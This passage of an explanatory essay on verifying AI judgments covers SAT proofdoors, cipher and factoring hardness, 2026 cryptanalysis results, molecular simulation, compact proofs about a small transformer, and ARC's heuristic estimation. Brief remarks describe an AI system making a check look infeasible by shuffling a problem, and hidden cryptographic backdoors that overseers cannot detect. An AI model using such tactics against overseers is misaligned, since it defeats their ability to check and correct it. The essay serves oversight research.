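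A proofdoor is *small* if its summaries are short, each line of a summary depends on only a few lines of the previous summary, and the parts have a simple enough structure. Singh and colleagues proved that an unsatisfiable formula with a small proofdoor has a proof of polynomial length, and that an idealised CDCL solver can find one efficiently.

Each cut has many possible summaries. The strongest contains everything the earlier parts imply about the shared variables, and the weakest contains just enough to produce the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues tried to compute both, and one in between. In many linear families, the strongest summaries stayed below a fixed size no matter how many steps the formula covered. In most of the exponential families they could measure, the summaries grew exponentially.

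They also tested whether CaDiCaL was in effect working out the summaries as it ran. Its learned clauses rarely match a summary word for word, so they checked whether the clauses allowed the same deductions in the right order. For the in-between summaries, the match was perfect in 102 of the 133 linear families where the test finished, compared with 7 of 18 exponential ones.

The evidence is better for the linear families than for the exponential ones. With the strongest summaries, the test finished on only four exponential families, three of which passed. It ran out of time on most of the others. The researchers acknowledge that their three samples may have missed a small proofdoor. They have shown fairly well that when CDCL is fast on these circuits, there is usually a chain of short summaries and the solver usually finds it.

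That helps less with prediction, because finding a small proofdoor is itself NP-hard, and attempts to compute the summaries often ran out of time or memory. Zulkoski and colleagues had noticed the same problem with other measures, many of which take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve. An overseer who wants to know in advance whether a judgment will take little work to spell out can't find out this way, except perhaps by trying it on small versions and watching how the work grows.

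### What scrambling did

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the clauses, and of the conditions within each clause, in formulas from linear families. They swapped true and false as well, with a probability of 1%. These changes don't affect whether a formula has a solution or the length of its shortest proof, yet CaDiCaL's solving time rose by 738% on average.

The in-between summaries often became larger too. The researchers could compute them for at least three different numbers of steps in 184 of the shuffled families. Their size still grew linearly in 27.7% of these families, grew exponentially in another 27.7%, and fitted neither pattern in the rest. Shuffling probably had this effect because CaDiCaL's early guesses depend on the order in which it reads the formula, and the original order followed the circuit from one step to the next.

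So the solver can miss a short proof, much as some checkers positions have small search trees that take too much computation to find. An AI system may save an overseer most of the work by presenting a problem in a helpful order, or make an easy check look infeasible by shuffling the same problem.

### Why ciphers resist

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into unreadable text, which someone with the key can decrypt almost instantly. The cipher's rules can be written as a SAT formula, and you can then use a solver to search for the key that turns a known message into a known output. AES, the most widely used cipher, processes the message in a series of simple rounds, like the steps of a circuit. Solvers can break versions with very few rounds. No known SAT attack on the full cipher does better than trying the keys one by one, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys of 128 bits.

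Circuits have parts that depend mostly on their neighbours, as do many kinds of natural data, but ciphers are designed to mix bits until every output bit depends on every bit of the message and the key. In AES, two rounds are enough for every byte to depend on every byte of the message, and the full cipher has at least ten. Changing one bit of the message then changes about half of the output bits. A key with one wrong bit out of 128 gives an output that looks no closer to the right one than the output of a completely wrong key. A failed guess therefore gives the solver very little information it can use elsewhere.

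A cut through the middle of a cipher probably has no short, useful summary. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues tested no ciphers and nobody has proved that AES lacks a shortcut.

### Average-case hardness and trapdoors

NP-completeness is a worst-case property, but cipher designers need average-case hardness, so that a key drawn at random is almost certain to be hard to find. A cipher with a few unbreakable keys and billions of weak ones would be worthless.

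How hard it is to factor a number depends on the distribution it is drawn from. Half of all whole numbers are even and a third are divisible by 3, so a random 600-digit number usually has a factor that anyone can find at once. But if the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, no known method on an ordinary computer can recover them in a reasonable time, even though multiplying them takes a tiny fraction of a second.

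The RSA cryptosystem uses this to build a *trapdoor*, a piece of secret information that makes a hard task easy. In an example with small numbers, the primes 61 and 53 multiply to 3233. To encrypt the number 65, anyone can raise it to the 17th power, divide by 3233 and keep the remainder, which is 2790. Raising 2790 to the power of 2753 and again taking the remainder after division by 3233 gives back 65. The numbers 3233 and 17 are public, and 2753 is secret. Someone who knows the primes can easily work out the secret number, because multiplying it by 17 must leave a remainder of 1 after division by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1). With primes of realistic size, there is no known fast way to find the secret number from the public numbers alone.

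Someone who holds the trapdoor can therefore compute a verdict easily when no one else feasibly can. With factoring, the holder can at least convince an overseer by revealing the primes. Whoever trains a model can also use cryptography to hide certain behaviour in it, so that an overseer with realistic computing power cannot find that behaviour by examining the model.

### What 2026 showed about assumed hardness

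Researchers assume that factoring is hard, and that nearly every cipher in use is hard to break, because decades of attempts have failed. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, had survived only two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. This took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

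Key strength is measured in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, but the two years of review had clearly been weak evidence that its keys were hard to break.

The factoring records of 2026 came from better engineering. The previous record was RSA-250, factored in February 2020. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, credits Eric Lu with factoring the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 sixteen days later. The number in each name is the length of the challenge number, in decimal digits for RSA-250 and RSA-260 and in bits for RSA-896. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took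 ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two 135-digit prime factors.

RSA-896 is only about seven times as hard to factor as RSA-250, by the standard formula for the running time of the best known method. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number also used as an example in research on debate, is about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896. At the efficiency Weis achieved, factoring RSA-2048 would take roughly a trillion GPU-years.

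Other results of 2026 overturned theoretical assumptions without changing anything in practice. The *exponential time hypothesis* says that 3-SAT, the version with three conditions per clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case with n variables, for some constant c above zero. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that this is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model without human input, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

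Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm uses exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula with that many. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Theorists have lost an exponential lower bound they had relied on since 1999, but CaDiCaL takes as long on every circuit as it did before.

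The same is largely true so far of a quantum attack on *structured lattices* that Anthropic published in November. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and structured ones underlie several of the new standards due to replace RSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) confirms in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the computation the attack needs grows far more slowly with one measure of size than anyone had expected. But even at the smallest standard key sizes, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks need much less computation. The attack exploits the regular algebraic structure of these lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems whose lattices lack this structure, though those systems are less efficient.

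Proofs that a problem is hard remain rare, and they too can reveal little about practical sizes. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing the permanent, a quantity defined on an n-by-n table of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant were 1, the bound for a 1,000-by-1,000 table would be about half a million operations, which is fewer than the table has entries, while the best known method takes about 2^1000 operations.

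The most consequential finding of the year may be the one announced on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards. The companies are not publishing their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much less computation an attack now takes, but attacking the affected systems always required less than cryptographers had assumed.

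## Images and molecules: functions built from local parts

There are too many possible photographs to go through, just as there are too many cipher keys, yet people and networks can still recognise a dog. A common explanation is that such judgments combine many small parts, each depending on only a few inputs. A judgment with this form can be spelled out briefly, but it may be hard to show that a real judgment has this form, and harder still to find the parts.

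### Counting table entries

Suppose a function takes n yes/no inputs and returns a yes or a no. If nothing else is known about it, the only way to write it down is a table with 2^n entries, one for each combination of inputs. Ten inputs need 1,024 entries, twenty inputs need about a million, and 1,024 inputs need about 1.8 × 10^308.

Now suppose the function is a tree. The 1,024 inputs form 512 pairs, and a small function takes each pair and returns a yes or a no. Another 256 functions take those answers in pairs, then 128, and so on, until a single function in the tenth layer returns the verdict. The tree has 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 small functions. Each has two inputs, so its table has four entries, for a total of 4,092. Checking the verdict for one setting of the inputs means looking up 1,023 of those entries, which takes less than an hour at three seconds each.

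These small functions have *sparse dependence*, meaning that each depends on only a few inputs, however many there are in total. If the inputs have a natural order, as pixels along a row do, and the inputs in each pair are neighbours, the functions also have *locality*.

Very few functions fit this tree. There are 16 ways to fill in a table of four entries, so the tree can represent at most 16^1023, or 2^4092, of the 2^(2^1024) possible functions. A function picked at random almost certainly isn't one of them, so the saving is available only if the functions people care about are very unusual.

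### Why images might have this form

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that the functions that matter in practice are unusual because of physics. Things directly affect only what is near them, the same laws apply everywhere, and the formulas usually multiply no more than four variables together. Suppose a microphone records 1,000 air pressures in a row. A formula for their probability that multiplies at most two pressures together has 501,501 adjustable numbers. If only neighbouring measurements interact, that falls to about 2,000, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, it falls to three.

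Images also form in stages. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a single bit (cat or dog) sets the probabilities for colour, body shape and posture. These features determine a picture, and later stages move it, rescale it and add a background. Lin and colleagues prove that if each stage depends only on the one before, an observer can work back from the picture to the animal one stage at a time without losing any further information.

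The stages matter because they can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers together. A deeper network can multiply them in pairs, using about four neurons for each multiplication. For 1,024 numbers, that is a little over 4,000 neurons instead of at least 2^1024. Naming intermediate results can shorten a written explanation in the same way, as it does for the pigeonhole formula.

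All this makes it plausible that recognising a dog has a short reconstruction, but Lin and colleagues don't measure whether photographs have the structure they describe. They call the cat-or-dog example contrived and say that anyone who assumes locality has to check it case by case. Scrambling the variables or leaving some out can destroy locality.

### What the theorems prove

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators make a more general claim. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from small functions whose number grows at most polynomially with d, each with at most a constant number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can compute in polynomial time has this property, as Poggio and Maia Fraser conjectured in 2024. A simple model computer changes its memory at each step by a rule that reads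 only a few symbols, so a polynomial-time computation can be written out as a circuit with polynomially many gates, each with few inputs. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives a version where each gate has at most three inputs.

The theorem is too general to reveal much about images. Ciphers are compositionally sparse too, because anyone with the key can run them quickly, so compositional sparsity can't explain why recognising dogs is easier to learn than breaking AES. The theorem also doesn't help an overseer much, since the small steps it guarantees may be arithmetic without reasons.

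Danhofer and colleagues also give an older result on network size. A network with one hidden layer may need about (1/ε)^d parameters to approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error of ε, and a deep network about d/ε². For 1,024 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 10^1024 parameters for the shallow network and roughly 100,000 for the deep one. But the deep network's connections have to match the function's structure, so either its designer already knows the function's parts or training has to find them.

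It is still an assumption about the world that practical problems have few enough parts, of a kind that training can find. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) doubts it, and quotes proponents who had earlier admitted that their arguments from physics and neuroscience were not yet rigorous. Its counterexample is the path of a mass attracted by many other masses. This seems a better objection to locality than to sparse dependence. Every body affects every other, but the total pull is a sum over pairs, and 1,024 bodies have only 523,776 pairs, which a computer can add up at each small time step.

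### Molecules

Chemistry provides better evidence, because researchers have measured how the work grows. Electrons in a molecule occupy slots called spin-orbitals, each either full or empty. With n slots there are up to 2^n combinations, and a complete description of the electrons' quantum state includes a number for each. The usual task is to find the *ground-state energy*, the lowest energy the electrons can have, which chemists use to work out a molecule's shape and how fast it reacts. The standard target is an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).

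In the worst case, this takes exponential time on an ordinary computer. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists don't expect even quantum computers to solve every case efficiently. Many researchers nevertheless hoped that real molecules would be hard for ordinary computers and easy for quantum ones. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) looked for evidence of this.

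Chemists avoid the full list of combinations in several ways. *Coupled cluster* methods start from one simple arrangement of the electrons and add corrections that move a few electrons at a time. The *density matrix renormalization group* (DMRG) puts the orbitals in a line and limits how much information can pass across each cut, rather like the short summaries in the circuit formulas. Methods of this kind work well when distant parts of a molecule have little to do with each other. Lee and colleagues tested them on the following systems:

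| System | Sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen molecule | One molecule | Error fell polynomially as computation increased |
| Alkanes (chains of carbon and hydrogen) | 20 to 120 carbon atoms | Computation grew almost linearly |
| Iron-sulfur clusters | 2, 4 and 8 metal atoms | The DMRG description needed for a fixed error per metal atom grew more slowly after 4 atoms |
| Heisenberg model (a simplified magnet) | 27 to 1,000 sites | Computation grew almost linearly, with a nearly constant relative error |
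| Hubbard model (used to study superconductors) | 16 to 64 sites | Error fell polynomially as the description grew |

They found no evidence that classical methods need exponential effort on such systems. They also found a problem for quantum computers, which need a starting state that resembles the true ground state. For the largest iron-sulfur cluster, the best simple starting state had a weight of about 10^-7 in the true ground state, so the standard quantum method would need about ten million repetitions.

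This is reasonable evidence against exponential cost in ordinary chemistry, but it isn't proof, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Three sizes of iron-sulfur cluster are too few to distinguish polynomial growth from slow exponential growth, and alkanes are among the simplest large molecules. Local interactions don't guarantee an easy problem either, because they can conflict in ways that change the best overall arrangement.

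*Classification of electronic structures and state preparation for quantum computation* (2024) replies that quantum computers keep their advantage for molecules that are intractable for classical computers but have a good starting state. *Rapid initial state preparation for the quantum simulation of strongly correlated molecules* (2024) accepts that simple starting states can be poor and develops better ones. The disagreement continues. Kammerlander and colleagues report that researchers widely assume some classes of molecules and materials are typically hard, but nobody has proved this or defined the classes precisely.

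### One famous molecule

FeMo-co, the cluster of iron and molybdenum that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, was long a favourite example of a molecule that would take a quantum computer to simulate. The first widely used model of it had 108 slots for electrons. The chemist Garnet Chan recalls in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* that this model took only a few hours to solve on a laptop, because it left out the unpaired electrons that make the real cluster difficult.

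A better model has 152 slots, and so up to 5.7 × 10^45 combinations. Chan's group estimated its ground-state energy in January 2026, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026). They realised that the low-energy states were mostly simple and that the hard part was knowing which one to start from. There are 35 patterns of electron spins, 18 ways to distribute the charges among the iron atoms for each pattern, and 125 ways to place the three extra electrons, which makes 78,750 starting points. The researchers ranked these with a fast method, kept the top 840, and narrowed those to three with increasingly computationally demanding methods. For one of the three, coupled cluster and DMRG gave estimates about 0.6 kcal/mol apart. The DMRG calculations took 2.8 million processor-core hours.

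The exponential space therefore mattered much less than a list of 78,750 items, but learning what should be on the list took decades of chemistry. In *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, Chan (2024) had conjectured that classical methods converge without exponential effort from a good starting state, which he describes as a working assumption. Finding that state is NP-hard in general. In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), the quantum computing theorist James Whitfield objects that twenty years of work can solve any single system and that the solution may not transfer to others. Quantum researchers have begun to adjust. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses FeMo-co only as a benchmark and no longer as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

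An overseer can check only part of such a result. Any trial description of the electrons has an energy at or above the true minimum, so it proves an upper bound on that minimum. The best strict upper bound from Zhai and colleagues is 8.76 kcal/mol above their DMRG estimate. They reached the estimate by extrapolation, for which they say there is no formal theory. They estimate that a strict bound within 1 kcal/mol would take about four billion core hours.

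This kind of certificate has already exposed errors. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) reports states of the enzyme cytochrome P450 with energies up to 20 kcal/mol below the published values, so those values must have been too high. It also shows that DMRG can settle on a wrong state while passing strict convergence tests. An overseer can therefore refute a claimed minimum by finding a state with lower energy, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the claim is correct.

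Koh and colleagues also compared the costs of classical and quantum calculations for seven systems. At an optimistic price of $7,000 per hour for a future quantum computer, classical computers were cheaper for six. For the seventh, FeMo-co, the cheaper option depended on the classical method and the extrapolation. Four of the seven classical calculations had not reached the target accuracy, so the comparison relies partly on projections.

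### Parts that are hard to find

A function can have a very short description that is extremely hard to discover. *Parity* returns yes if an odd number of the relevant inputs are on. For the parity of all 1,024 inputs, every node of the tree can use the same four-entry table, which returns yes if exactly one of the node's two inputs is on. A flat list of the input combinations that give a yes would have 2^1023 entries.

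Now suppose that only ten of the 1,024 inputs are relevant and a learner must identify them from random examples. There are about 3.3 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. Around a hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right set, but a guess with nine correct inputs predicts no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed by methods that learn from noisy averages over many examples. With k relevant inputs out of n, the bound grows like n^k. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that, for parity, this direction is almost the same whichever inputs are relevant.

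How hard parity is to learn depends on the method and the help available. Without noise, each example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve such equations, finds the relevant inputs in polynomial time. Researchers believe that even slight noise makes the problem hard again. A network with carefully chosen starting weights can learn parity by gradient descent. A teacher could also reveal the running result after each relevant input, so the learner would only have to learn four-entry tables. If gradient descent has produced a network that works well, the function it learned probably isn't much like parity. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, although a person may not be able to find the parts that training found.

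Local connections can also be too dense for standard algorithms, such as the piece-by-piece method for circuits, which needs a small treewidth. A tree has a treewidth of 1, while a 1,000-by-1,000 pixel grid has a treewidth of 1,000, even if each pixel connects only to its immediate neighbours. A boundary table for black and white pixels could therefore need 2^1000 entries. Networks of friendships or web links lack this regular layout and are often even more interconnected.

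Even a small circuit may consist of parts that nobody has words for. In Poggio's construction, a gate might compute one symbol in a computer's memory at step 40,112. A tree for recognising dogs might have a few nodes that respond to ears or fur, and hundreds that respond to unnamed combinations of edges. Danhofer and colleagues point out that the same function can have many decompositions, and which one a network learns is an open question. They cite an encouraging case in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internally represents Texas before it answers Austin. A person can check both steps with an atlas.

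## A small transformer: proving what it does without running every input

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. Someone who knows the parts of a trained network can try to prove what it does without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a network small enough that a computer can also run every input. Their results therefore show how much work each shortcut saves and how much accuracy the proof loses.

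### Sixteen million inputs

The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it has only one layer and 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights with K = 4, the largest K for which they could feasibly run every input. On average, the copies got 99.92% of inputs right.

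Running the transformer on every input proves that figure, but there are 64^K inputs, which is 16.8 million for K = 4 and about 1.2 × 10^18 for K = 10. Gross and colleagues estimate that even K = 4 takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

Their shorter proofs have two parts. The first is an argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this design, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

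### How the mechanism shortens the proof

All 151 networks learned the same method. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, gives each of the K numbers a weight and passes on the weighted mixture. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 230,000 times the weight of 30. The network then outputs whichever number dominates the mixture, and the order of the inputs hardly matters.

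The first shortcut works because the head produces a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To show that the network gets the input 12, 7, 40, 25 right, it is roughly enough to check 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25. Both have the same largest number as the original, the same last number, which matters because the network gives its answer from that position, and only one other number. The program therefore goes through combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 64^3 = 262,144 of these, however large K is.

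This proof removes the exponential growth. Going from four inputs to ten multiplies the computation it needs by about six, compared with about 170 billion for the brute-force proof. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

Gross and colleagues then tried 100 still shorter strategies, which go through pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything else. Some also replace a table of the network's internal scores with a simpler "low-rank" version and put a limit on the difference. In this selection, v is the number of possible values (64) and d is the size of the network's internal vectors (32):

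| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations at K = 4 | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^(K+1)·K·d | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | v³K² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | v²K² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, low-rank attention scores | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Pairs, attention scores never multiplied out | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% |

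The networks are the same in every row, so the falling percentages reflect only what each proof fails to show. At this size, the last two proofs don't use fewer operations than the plain version with pairs, though they might on larger networks. The operation counts for all the proofs with pairs still include the term v²d, because the researchers didn't understand the copying weights well enough to avoid multiplying them out.

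A program can recover some of the lost accuracy by rearranging the parts of a score before bounding them. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number, the first part is 10 and the second is between −9.1 and −8.9. For another value, the first is −9 and the second is between 9.9 and 10.1. The sum is never below 0.9, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of −18.1. If it first moves the second part's average for each value of the largest number into the first part, it gets 0.9. Without this step, the guarantee for pairs falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

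Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained and has to read off from the network. Brute force treats the network as a table with about a billion entries. The proof with combinations of three leaves about 16,000 numbers unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. That is far fewer than the table has, but the network itself has only 8,320 weights, so the proofs remove the need to run every input while still being about as detailed as the network.

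### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

The table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with this pattern causes only a small error. An even shorter proof would simplify each weight matrix that produces the table, without multiplying the original matrices together. Each simplification also causes a small error. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combine in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

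A proof has to assume that the errors add up unless it can show why they cancel. If 1,000 unrelated errors are each 0.01 in size, they could add up to 10, but the total will typically be about 0.3 because some are positive and some negative. They may cancel for no particular reason, in which case the proof has no short way to show that they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common. Errors can compound with every extra layer, so the problem is likely to be worse in a large language model than in this network.

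Better understanding does help. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single simple pattern. But these networks have only one layer and lack the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that make up much of an ordinary transformer, and their task can be programmed in one line.

### How hard it is to find the mechanism

The length of a proof doesn't measure the work of discovering the mechanism. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied this discovery step in 2024 and 2025, most fully in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They asked how hard it is, in the worst case, to answer various questions about circuits in MLPs, which are plain stacks of neurons. A *circuit* is a part of a network responsible for some behaviour.

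Many natural questions about a network's circuits are intractable. Deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a single input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit can be intractable. Many of these questions also aren't fixed-parameter tractable in features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size, and finding an approximate answer is often intractable too.

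More modest questions are easy to answer. One is finding a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't work without, even if it also contains neurons it doesn't need. If you switch off the neurons one by one in any fixed order, the output changes at some point, and the neurons still on just before that point form such a circuit. With a million neurons, you can find such a point in about 20 runs by repeatedly halving the range. It is also easy to find a neuron that responds to every input on one list and to none on another.

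The hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode other hard problems, and don't show how common such networks are among trained ones. The 151 small transformers aren't hard in this way, since standard tools revealed their mechanism. For language models, researchers use methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. The computation required by the one in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows only with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. So the worst-case results rule out a general method for finding the smallest circuit, but an overseer may not need the smallest one.

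### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) call such estimates *heuristic arguments*. To make one, they treat quantities as independent unless they know of a reason why they aren't, so unexplained errors mostly cancel instead of adding up.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) did this for a similar network with K = 10, which has too many possible inputs to run them all. The method works forward from the inputs to the output. It splits the possible values of each internal quantity, from lowest to highest, into ten equally likely groups and keeps only the average of each group. In about three seconds, it estimated that the network assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, compared with a measured 0.99990. But on copies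 of the network with random noise added to the weights, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. An estimate can overstate a network's accuracy without warning, whereas a proof of the kind above can only understate it.

Sampling is an alternative to both. Running 10,000 random inputs through one of the small transformers typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, and the number of samples needed doesn't grow with K. An overseer who only wants the average accuracy can therefore avoid the exponential computation. Sampling fails when the overseer cares about a very rare event. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it once would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about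 the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

In 2025, ARC made matching sampling its main goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator which, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's weights. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this formally, but roughly it means that the estimator can't rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose it runs 100 of the 2^n inputs and the output is 1 each time. If it has found no reason for this and would otherwise estimate the average output as 0, its estimate has to be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1.

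Such an explanation is not an explicit reconstruction. ARC expects it to be as incomprehensible to people as the network, so an algorithm would read it. The principle doesn't require that the algorithm can verify the explanation. ARC relies instead on the procedure that produces it during training.

### Random networks, and then trained ones

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each neuron's average activation and how pairs of neurons vary together. More precise versions also calculate how groups of three or four neurons vary together. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions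 beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in two-layer networks and 10 to 100 in four-layer ones, for the same number of operations. With eight layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling.

The method does even better on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling would almost certainly have missed such events. Earlier methods that use the weights also beat naive sampling at estimating rare events on trained transformers with one to four layers, according to the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*.

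Depth remains a problem. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to find better estimators for random networks. The first round used networks with 32 layers, and the contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that careful sampling was still the best approach. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists networks half as deep and four times as wide for the second round, which closed in October. These networks should suit ARC's methods better.

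Trained networks are harder because training can make particular relationships among many neurons important, and the method for random networks ignores most of these. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks that shows how early the difficulty begins. Several of them read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second largest:

| Weights | Length of list | Network's accuracy | What ARC could do |
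|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Calculate the error rate almost exactly |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly match sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explain some neurons, but not match sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula, and checked each one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The largest of the three networks has 16 neurons that each switch on or off at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2^160 patterns, though many can't occur. ARC found that several neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out, but most of the others have denser connections and no clear role. The exponential growth therefore appears even in a network about a twentieth the size of the one Gross and colleagues explained. Nobody knows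 whether it is unavoidable or whether ARC has missed a shortcut.

### Objections to the programme

If someone deliberately scrambles a network's weights, it may be impossible to explain the network from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts this, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out its plan to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

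A former ARC researcher objects that much of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, a model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. An explanation has to include such facts as given, but it can't also include "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as given, since that is what an overseer wants explained. A search for the best explanation could also waste effort explaining too much. If a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the search might try to rediscover gravity.

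ARC's answer is to learn about the data from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the network. The network needs this analysis because training may have shaped it to look good to its developers, whereas nobody has shaped the rest of the world to fool them. This seems reasonable, but ARC has spent little time on the details and hasn't shown that the data and the network can be separated in a real language model.

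In *returning to arc*, Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. Christiano estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

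## Mathematical proofs: checking a result without reproducing the insight

Mathematicians can often check a result without knowing how anyone thought of it. When Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920, he left nearly 3,900 results, many of them without proofs. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Alex Zhu's 2019 post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses this history to challenge factored cognition. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason to think that such steps would have produced them. If they would not have, HCH (the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves) might not know everything that an AI system reasoning like Ramanujan would know.

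### The house on the street

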